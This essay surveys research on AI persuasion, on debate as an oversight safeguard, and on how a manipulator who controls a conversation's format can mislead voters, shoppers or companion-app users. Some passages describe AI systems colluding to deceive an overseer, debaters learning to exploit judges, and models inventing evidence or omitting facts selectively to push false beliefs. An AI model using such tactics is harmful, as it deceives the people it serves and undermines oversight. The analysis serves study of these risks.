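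Now the manipulator adds an opponent who presents only one of the six pieces of evidence against the claim. If the listener knows there are ten pieces and believes she has heard everything that counts against the claim, she will infer that the other nine support it. Her odds become 1.5^(9 − 1), or about 25.6, a probability of 96%. Even if the opponent presented three of the six, she would be at 84%. If she saw all ten pieces, she would be at 31%.

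These figures depend on her belief that the opponent did its best. A listener who only counts the evidence she has seen, three pieces for and one against, ends at 69%, so the manipulator would have done better with her if there had been no opponent. The experiments described so far can't show which reaction is more common, because the researchers didn't deliberately choose honest speakers who would lose.

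In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had the same language model play an honest speaker, a dishonest speaker and the judge. They told the honest speaker to explain the correct answer neutrally and without persuasion, and the dishonest speaker to defend a common misconception forcefully and admit no doubt. Each spoke once, and neither could reply. One question asked for the historic Spanish football club in white and black whose name begins with "Real". The correct answer was Real Unión, but the dishonest speaker argued for Real Madrid.

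All five models tested, which were small and open, sometimes chose the falsehood, often with high confidence. Most did worse on ordinary questions than on questions designed to mislead. Agarwal and Khanna were studying persuasive style, but they matched an honest speaker who wasn't allowed to persuade against a dishonest one who had to, which is close to what a manipulator would choose. The study can't show how much of the damage came from that mismatch, because it has no condition in which both speakers argue equally hard, and a judge built from the same model as the speakers may already have held the misconception.

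### Two systems working together

A hand-picked opponent may be sincere, such as a poor speaker whom a broadcaster invites to represent a cause, while a colluding opponent may be able but isn't trying to expose the lie. Suppose the politician, now more suspicious, asks a second AI about his adviser. The two systems disagree at length over whether the adviser's motive is ambition or resentment, but neither questions whether the adviser is undermining anyone. The politician has watched a real argument, but it has made the central falsehood look like something both sides accept.

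During training, the zero-sum reward is meant to prevent collusion, since neither system can gain unless the other loses. Once the systems are in use, nothing comparable prevents it. Rushing thinks that even AIs with different goals might collude if deceiving the same person served them both. He supports this with a story and an argument, not evidence, and he leaves the question open, calling it complex. As one precaution, he suggests avoiding large shared memory banks, which copies of one AI could use to coordinate across a government.

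Systems can also fail together without colluding. Two copies of a model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so one may not recognise a falsehood that the other repeats in good faith. In either case, the politician would see two apparently independent advisers agreeing on something false. Asking a system from a different developer should reduce the risk of shared mistakes. Whether it would also reduce the risk of collusion depends on the two systems' goals, which the politician cannot find out.

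### When the judge is the weak point

Judges can also go wrong when both sides have the same facts and neither is holding back. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 68 AI-written debates about four detective stories with known culprits. Both speakers had the same evidence and were told not to invent any. In 64 of the debates, one side's later speeches used a style meant to exploit a common bias, such as the tendency to mistake jargon for expertise. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The manipulative style moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

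Two features of the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an open contest. The researchers kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also reused the other side's original speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to point out a fallacy or ask what a piece of jargon meant. The result shows that an opponent's presence alone doesn't cancel manipulation, but it is weaker evidence about an opponent who notices the manipulation and objects. The study was also too small to show which of the four styles worked.

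Systematic errors in judging all point the same way, so they don't cancel out over many judgments as random errors tend to, and a debater can learn to rely on them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that these errors could let dishonest debaters win, in a 2026 paper summarised in Carro and colleagues' study of human and AI judges. They suggest juries of varied judges as a partial remedy.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury, with modest results. Individuals who read a debate were right about 61% of the time. Accuracy was 62.5% when the researchers grouped these people's answers and took a vote, and 65.3% when more confident people's votes had more weight. Expanding panels of identical AI judges from three members to seven did not reliably improve accuracy, because a majority that shares a false belief outvotes the other members. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-member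 panels of mixed models, but slightly lowered it in panels of a single model.

Another remedy gives the opponent more power. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. It lets Bob overrule the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. If both debaters are perfect, Alice can win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any such small set of answers.

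The post itself notes that it is hard to decide which questions to count. A judge who is wrong about 1% of everyday questions may be wrong about most of the strange ones that skilled debaters steer towards. A manipulator who decides what a listener thinks about has the same advantage, and the listener has no one like Bob to overrule her mistakes. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε where nobody knows the right answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts could check some of them, and that developers could otherwise raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little.

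Training could make this worse, because a system that practises on a judge may learn the judge's weaknesses. The evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and co-authors in which training through debate improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which found less exploitation of the scoring with debate than with a standard method of training on AI feedback. One AI judge in that study was instructed to ignore persuasive language and to be wary of impressive theorems that may not exist, but people talking to a chat assistant seldom get such warnings.

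### Who guarantees a fair opponent

Supporters of debate can reply that these failures don't refute it. The 2018 proposal assumed two competing agents of similar strength, and a debate with a weak or colluding opponent doesn't meet that condition. UK AISI's later *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how a developer might argue that a system is safe, also explicitly requires good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that the systems explore enough strategies during training. On this view, the failures above show what a developer needs to get right.

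The reply is a sound defence of debate for training, although Liu's result suggests that good human input will be hard to secure. It is a much weaker defence of debate as a way to protect the public. If debate protects people only when several conditions hold, a manipulator may be able to defeat it by breaking any one of them, without silencing the opponent.

Debate works as a safeguard only if the opponent meets fairly demanding conditions. The opponent must want the false claim to fail and be better than the listener at recognising that it is false. The manipulator must not have chosen, paid or instructed the opponent. The opponent must also know roughly what the listener has heard and be able to make at least one objection that the listener can and will check.

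In a laboratory, researchers choose the two systems, assign the sides and know the right answer. A developer can do much of this during training. When the voter opens his chat assistant, only the operator is in a similar position, and the operator wants him to vote "no".

An outside body could certify opponents instead. Elasky and colleagues propose checking, before anyone relies on a critic, whether it beats the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. An auditor could run the same two checks on a tool that offers the public a second opinion. But the checks require test questions with known answers, which exist for code but are scarce for ballot measures. A good score would also be weak evidence against collusion, since a system could argue honestly during the test and dishonestly afterwards.

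The other possible opponent is someone who stands to lose if the lie succeeds, such as the adviser in Rushing's story. He knows what he has been doing, his job depends on being believed, and the AI didn't pick him. He may argue less well than the AI, but the politician can call him in and put the accusation to him. The voter, by contrast, would have to find someone from the "yes" campaign and show them the chat.

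## What it means to control the format

A private chat has only one speaker and one listener unless somebody adds a third participant, so a manipulator can leave out the honest opponent with no effort, which is consistent with premise 2. Format control also has other parts, and each can affect what the listener believes.

The voter with the chat assistant has real counterparts. In the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election, the political group Defend Our Courts hired Convos, which builds campaign chatbots, to help the candidate Chris Taylor. Deseret News (2026) reported that the group messaged more than a million voters and got more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. One text, which Wisconsin Public Radio published, introduced "a virtual assistant" that would answer questions about Taylor's record until the polls opened on Tuesday. Taylor won by a large margin, though that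 doesn't show that the chatbot helped. The text disclosed that a virtual assistant would be answering, and campaigns are supposed to promote their candidates, so this was one-sided persuasion but not obviously manipulation.

### Six levers

The most basic way to control the format is to decide who may speak. A voter in Wisconsin could write to the chatbot and get an answer, but Taylor's opponent couldn't join the conversation. In a debate, the rules guarantee the other side at least one turn.

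Controlling the format also means controlling order and timing. The Wisconsin chatbot contacted people whom the group had identified as undecided shortly before they voted, which left rivals little time to respond. Order may matter less than timing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chat assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the search engine ranked sponsored books near the top, people chose one 22.4% of the time, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chat assistant listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%, which was not significantly higher. It was 61.2% when the assistant was instructed to promote those books, so what the assistant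 said about a book mattered far more than the book's position.

Length and speed are a third part of the format that a manipulator can control. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the AI wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The human persuaders were better at asking questions, but the AI was more persuasive.

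The manipulator also chooses the evidence. According to Deseret News, Convos trains its chatbots entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. A voter can ask one about anything, including the rival candidate, but the answer will come from one campaign's material.

On a public forum, a stranger who knows better can reply to a misleading post, but nobody else sees a text conversation between a campaign and a voter. Bystanders therefore can't object, and rival campaigns don't learn what the voter was told. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reports that campaigns also use these conversations to learn what each voter wants, and use the answers to shape later messages.

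Finally, the manipulator can control whether the target knows that persuasion is under way. Salvi and colleagues tested both disclosure and concealment. In one condition, they warned people that the assistant would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored". This did little to protect people, as 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance. In another condition, they told the assistant to hide what it was doing. It then had to be less forceful, and only 40.7% chose a sponsored book, but just 14.6% noticed any bias. A manipulator therefore has to trade persuasive strength against concealment.

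Disclosure laws for political chatbots cover even less than that label did. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Voters then know they are talking to a chatbot, but not what information it will leave out.

### Skill, lies and selection

Controlling the format means setting the rules of the debate, including who gets to speak. It is separate from skill at arguing, since a mediocre speaker who sets the rules can beat a brilliant one by never giving them a turn. A speaker loses this advantage as soon as somebody else sets the rules, but can still use their skill at arguing in a fair debate as well as in a private chat.

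Controlling the format is also different from lying. Suppose the ballot measure would raise property taxes to repair bridges. The assistant tells the voter that the measure would cost an average household $90 a year, that auditors criticised the last round of repairs, and that the local newspaper opposes it. All three statements are true, so a fact-checker would find nothing in the transcript to correct. But the assistant doesn't mention that engineers have rated one of the bridges unsafe or that poorer households are exempt from the tax.

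A voter who doubts a false statement can check it, but to catch an omission he has to suspect that something is missing, and nothing in the transcript indicates what. An opponent who knew about the unsafe bridge could mention it in one line. Selection therefore depends on format control much more than skill does, because it stops working once someone is free to add the missing facts.

### What length and speed are worth

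Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, measured how much of an AI's persuasiveness depends on length and speed. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The median chat took 14 minutes. The persuader was either a person or one of several leading AI models instructed to rely on information, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

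The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to some of the best debaters in the world.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
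| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To help them perform well, the researchers let them pick the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. After the AI beat them, 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around it. The tool showed them the AI's instructions, how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only one point, which could be chance.

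Hackenburg's team then limited the AI instead, holding it to roughly the length of elite debaters' replies and making it wait about as long before answering. The debaters had written 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one, out of a total effect of about 14, so around 30% of the AI's effect depended on writing long replies quickly.

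Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra length helped because it held more claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were just as persuasive as the constrained AI while making between four and five claims, going by the increase the researchers report. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered more.

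Length may not help everywhere, either. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which deep conversations with a chatbot worked no better than a single basic argument.

In these results, the number of claims of any kind predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims. People were also barely more likely to feel that the persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false (r = 0.05). Both findings weaken a reassuring argument from the psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), that if persuasion needs evidence, reality limits what anyone can be talked into. Even if every claim had to be true, a manipulator who can fit in 37 claims would still have a lot of choice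 about which truths to include.

### Why debate removes this advantage

Debate experiments usually limit how much each side may write. One average reply from Hackenburg's AI would have used up nearly all of the 300 words each side had in Carro and colleagues' debates. Debate also shows the judge the other side's arguments before the first speaker can go on for long. Debate therefore takes away the ability to write at length, which gave the AI its advantage over expert humans, while a manipulator running a private chat can keep that ability.

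This also affects who could serve as an opponent. Suppose a volunteer from the "yes" campaign somehow joined the voter's chat. If she needed one minute to answer each of 37 claims, she would need 37 minutes to respond to a 14-minute conversation. She would have to answer a few claims and leave the rest unanswered, or bring an AI of her own.

Limiting the length of an AI's messages is not enough without an opponent. The constrained AI still moved people nearly ten points, as far as coached champion debaters could. A law that made campaign chatbots send short messages slowly might make them only as persuasive as an excellent human canvasser, but they would still never get tired and could talk to a million people.

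Participants in Hackenburg's study could argue back and could leave after the second turn, but no condition had an opposing speaker. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the 14 points an honest opponent would have cancelled. Two AIs without length limits might cancel each other out, or they might make so many claims that the listener gives up and goes with her first impression. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people who avoid such conversations may react differently.

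The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus. They could donate some of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers surveyed people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This makes control over timing more valuable to a manipulator, who can hold the conversation the weekend before the vote, when the effect only needs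 to last a few days.

### Listeners who don't argue back

In a private chat, only the listener can object. A voter can tell the assistant that it's wrong, but people seem to do this less when they think they are talking to a machine.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others believed they were talking to an AI. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's original view. People who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also disagreed less openly, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

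Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing somebody's mind and don't expect to change an AI's. Many said an AI's position was hard-coded, or doubted that it could hold an opinion. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already think, so those who don't argue have fewer reasons to resist persuasion.

The difference shrank or disappeared in three situations, all of which fit this explanation. Tomaino and his co-author told some people that the AI could be persuaded, and those people argued with it more. They gave others the explicit goal of persuading their partner, and those people also argued more. In the third situation, people got a message they couldn't answer, and the AI label no longer gave any advantage. The AI gained from its label only when people could have replied and mostly chose not to. A manipulator can therefore offer a right of reply at little risk.

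If this holds for politics, a rule that makes a chatbot identify itself could have the side effect of making voters argue with it less, because they would know it was a machine. However, the evidence is mixed. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which an AI changed people's beliefs about conspiracy theories whether they took it for a person or a machine. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan study of 482 adults facing personal dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. When an AI challenged their choice, they didn't become significantly less confident in it. People may defend a decision about their own relationships more firmly than an opinion about exercise.

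A listener who argues back isn't a good substitute for an honest opponent. Arguing back strengthens whatever he believed at the start, so it makes him resist true claims as much as false ones. He also can't bring up evidence he has never heard of. The AI may respond by arguing harder. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees questioned a language model's answers to a business problem, and the more they challenged it, the more strongly it defended its original answers.

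### How much does the manipulator really control?

An obvious objection to premise 2 is that few manipulators control everything a person sees. The voter has neighbours, a television and other apps on his phone. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, since few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes chatting with a stranger about policy.

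Figures from campaigns support them. Javaid quotes a partner at Vector Political, a firm that sends AI-written texts, who estimates that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages. By that estimate, 0.5–2% of the people contacted exchange ten or more messages. In Wisconsin, about 1% of the voters contacted had any conversation.

Partial control can still help a manipulator, who doesn't need to block all contrary evidence. In the earlier example with ten pieces of evidence, the manipulator's selection left a naive listener 77% confident in a false claim. If she then found two pieces of evidence against the claim elsewhere, she would still be 60% confident in it.

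How much control the manipulator needs depends largely on when the person decides. If she decides during the conversation, she sees only what the manipulator shows her, but if she decides weeks later, she may have seen a lot of other information.

| Setting | Who else can speak | Can outsiders see it? | Does the target know? | When the decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert accounts on social media | Anyone | Yes | No | At no fixed time |
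| Campaign chatbot by text | Nobody | No | Often, and in some states by law | Days or weeks later |
| Shopping assistant | Nobody | No | Only if the seller says so | Usually during the chat |
| Companion or dating app | Nobody | No | Not if the app is a fraud | Whenever the operator asks |

The objection is strongest for covert accounts. In 2025, Anthropic reported that an influence operation had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Claude also decided when these accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing they posted went viral. Other users could object, and the operators evidently at least expected some to. Candid.Technology reports that the accounts had instructions to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm.

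Such operators do control who appears to be speaking. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts in a covert campaign against new data centres in the United States. Readers who knew where the posts came from might have treated them differently. In *Can AI persuade us?*, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan mention another operation linked to China that wrote polarising posts for both sides of American politics. An operator with enough accounts can make a public thread look like an open debate by supplying both sides, including an opponent chosen to lose, but it can't stop a real opponent from joining in.

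Campaign chatbots are a harder case because the campaign has complete control inside the chat and very little outside it. Javaid reports that campaigns like text messages partly because they stay on a voter's phone and don't compete with a social media feed for attention. Vector Political claims that some people talk to its chatbot for hours. The practice is also spreading. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it was about halfway to its target of more than a hundred for the year. Most voters in a presidential race would hear the other side many times before voting, but when a local ballot measure gets almost no coverage, the chat might be most of what a voter hears about it.

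The objection is much weaker for shopping assistants. A customer can compare products elsewhere, but an assistant is meant to save her the trouble, and she may buy before the conversation ends. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had picked or take $1 instead, then had them choose again after revealing which books had been sponsored. In the groups where the assistant had promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. Participants may have liked the books, or the persuasion may have lasted. The stakes were tiny, though, and a customer might be more careful with a mortgage.

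Companies have begun testing sponsored content in AI chats, as Salvi and colleagues note. Since the top position in the chat brought so little benefit in their experiment, an advertiser would have good reason to pay for the assistant's recommendation instead.

Companion apps could give a manipulator the most control. The conversations are private and can continue for months, and the user may trust the companion more than anyone who warns her about it. This is close to the trusted assistant Barnes worried about in 2021. But the nearest documented cases are frauds, not attempts to change people's opinions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps set up to defraud users, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes romance scams among its cases. A person who thinks she is in a relationship doesn't know there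 is an argument, so she has no reason to look for the other side.

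## How far one-sided AI persuasion moves people, and whether a later rebuttal undoes it

A manipulator gains little from controlling the format if one-sided persuasion barely changes people's opinions, or if those opinions change back as soon as people hear the other side. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by paying participants to chat with an AI and asking for their opinions before and afterwards.

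### Candidates and ballot measures

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The researchers instructed the model to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences.

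The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had opposed that candidate moved most. 404 Media reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, but this is a different measure, since someone's support for a candidate can rise three points without changing their vote.

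Lin's team ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and Science in Poland reports effects about three times as large as the American one. The team also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the shift reached double digits. Of these studies, the Massachusetts experiment is the closest to the case of the voter with the chat assistant. Few people there probably had a settled opinion on the initiative, whereas most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years before.

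The models seem to have persuaded people largely through factual claims. Of the 27 strategies Lin's team examined, supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success. In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the model couldn't cite facts and data. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in every country the models supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stay truthful.

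About a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which voters at home may not know.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

The other large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* the same month. It analysed more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 AI models on 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and compared people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. The average shift was 9.4 percentage points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the position.

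The "levers" in the title are the things a persuader could change to get a bigger shift.

| What the persuader changes | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Uses the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Holds a conversation instead of showing one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Tells the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Has a second model pick the most persuasive of several draft replies | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
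| Uses a model that took ten times as much computing power to train | 1.6 |
| Gives the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Personal information mattered least, which is surprising because much of the worry about AI persuasion is about messages tailored to each voter. The 3.5-point gain came from training a model further without making it larger, so a manipulator doesn't need the biggest model. Having a second model pick replies for a small open one with 8 billion parameters raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o.

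The changes that made the models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of these changes would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. With that combination, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation.

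The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded anyone. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, an author of both December papers, says "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model trying to produce as many facts as it can runs short of true ones. A fact-checker would find plenty to correct in such a conversation, but the person might have changed her mind just as much if every claim had been true.

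A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, close to the one-third in the *Nature* study. So if a chatbot moves a voter by ten points, the voter will probably drift more than halfway back on their own within a month, but not before an election only days away.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

All these figures describe what people told researchers they thought. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The AI tried to persuade each person to sign a real petition, for example about nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that this was its aim. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address and agree to hear from the organisation behind the petition,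 and the study counted only those who finished.

After conversations averaging about seven minutes, people in the first experiment were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group who had chatted about something neutral. In the second experiment, the difference was 19.7 points. People also gave the organisation slightly more of their bonus, about 8 pence.

The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. In the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of conversation, the effects on support for the petition and on signing were almost unrelated across the 15 conditions (r = 0.05). The result was similar in the second experiment, which compared eight persuasive strategies (r = 0.18). Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions most but raised signatures least, by 16.2 points. The strategy that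 raised signatures most, by 23.7 points, let the AI mix all the techniques, including appeals to emotion, concrete plans for when and how to act, and requests for small commitments that grew step by step.

Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found a plausible reason for the gap. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did, and whom the AI got to act on their existing beliefs.

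This matters for premise 1 because the experiments on debate measured whether judges reached the right answer. An honest opponent can supply evidence that the manipulator left out, but someone who signs because the AI helped her make a plan may not have been missing any. The operator of the voter's assistant might do best by finding people who already lean towards "no" and getting them to the polling station. Nothing in that conversation would need a rebuttal, and it might not even be manipulation.

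### Paid attention

None of this shows that AI persuasion has much influence outside a study, where a campaign must first win people's attention. Simon thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder, which fits the small effects for presidential candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the long, fact-heavy conversations that worked best may be the ones people are least willing to have in their own time. But their participants stayed for seven turns on average, even though they could have left after two without losing pay.

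Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. Generating the text costs almost nothing, but reaching people is still expensive, so the saving is only a quarter to a half.

The Wisconsin campaign's chatbot had roughly 10,000 conversations in a statewide election. If one in twenty won a vote that the candidate would otherwise have lost, which is a guess, the chatbot added 500 votes. Local contests aren't obviously easier to swing. In a town with 20,000 voters, the same response rate of about 1% would produce 200 conversations, and one in twenty of those would be ten votes.

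Tadepalli (2026) goes further than Simon, arguing in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasiveness in studies doesn't carry over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working, and he finds no evidence that it is.

That is too strong. Private conversations leave little for outsiders to see, so a lack of visible effects is weak evidence that they had none. Even when a campaign's use of a chatbot is public, nobody can tell how many votes it changed without comparing similar voters who did and didn't use it. But Tadepalli is right that anyone who claims AI conversations swung an election has to show it, and so far nobody has.

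The sceptics' case also depends on how the manipulator reaches people. It is strong when the manipulator is a campaign that has to text a million strangers, but much weaker when the manipulator operates an assistant that people already open several times a day. The voter in the running example asked the assistant about the ballot measure himself, so its operator didn't need to compete for his attention.

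### Into a conspiracy theory and back out

Testing whether a rebuttal can reverse one-sided persuasion requires deliberately misleading people and then trying to correct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this in four studies with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). An earlier version came out in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

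Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that it was true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. Except in the third study, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. People could send up to ten messages and then rated their belief again. The researchers checked the theories and classed 91% as false.

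| AI model | Change in belief after it argued for the theory | Change after it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (study 1) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o (study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions to use only accurate arguments (study 3) | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (study 4) | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (study 4) | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 (study 4) | +20.9 | −18.5 |

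In the first two studies, the AI was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking it, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. In the fourth study, whether the AI was better at spreading or debunking theories depended on the model. The exception was GPT-5.2 (not in the table), which mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote. Belief fell by 14 points, so a manipulator would pick another model.

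Honest conversations did produce large shifts more often. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Misleading conversations seem to have made many people a little more open to a theory, while honest ones persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

The instruction to be accurate cut the misleading effect by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of the conversations with this instruction, the model never really argued for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect that standard GPT-4o had achieved. It did this by picking suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false. The voter's assistant does the same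 when it mentions the cost of the bridge repairs but not that the bridge is unsafe.

Participants who had heard the case for a theory received a two-part correction before they could leave. First, they read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and told to find and rebut each false claim.

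One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour, reached 99% after talking to the first AI, and dropped to 10% after the correction. Most changes were smaller. In the first study, average belief began at 55, rose by 13.6 points and then fell by 19.2, ending about six points below where it started. In the second study, it ended about three points below its starting point. The correction also reversed the effect in the fourth study, where the persuaders were newer models.

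The fourth study gave the same kind of session to people whom an AI had just talked out of a theory, and they did not go back to believing it. This suggests that the corrections didn't simply turn people against whatever they had heard last.

### Why that correction had an easy job

The correction also taught participants things they hadn't known at the start, so their belief could end below its starting point even if the misleading conversation still had some effect. A better comparison is with people who heard only the case against their theory. In the first study, their belief fell by 12.1 points, about six more than the final drop among people who were misled and then corrected. In the second study, the gap was almost ten points. The comparison is rough because the correcting AI was rebutting particular claims, not making the strongest possible case. Still, the correction may not have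 fully undone the effect of the misleading conversation.

The researchers gave the correction to everyone they had misled, as research ethics required. Participants didn't have to look for it or choose it over something more entertaining. They also got it immediately, before they had talked to friends or acted on what they had heard.

The notice that the earlier AI might have lied probably helped a great deal, but the experiment can't show how much, because no group got the rebuttal without first getting the notice, and no group got the notice alone. Outside a study, a rebuttal usually comes from a stranger or a rival, the two speakers accuse each other of dishonesty, and voters have no researcher to tell them which one to believe.

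A person misled by an AI may not suspect that he needs a correction, either. In the first study, participants rated the AI that misled them about as unbiased as the one that told them the truth. They also said the misleading AI made stronger arguments and that they had learned more from it.

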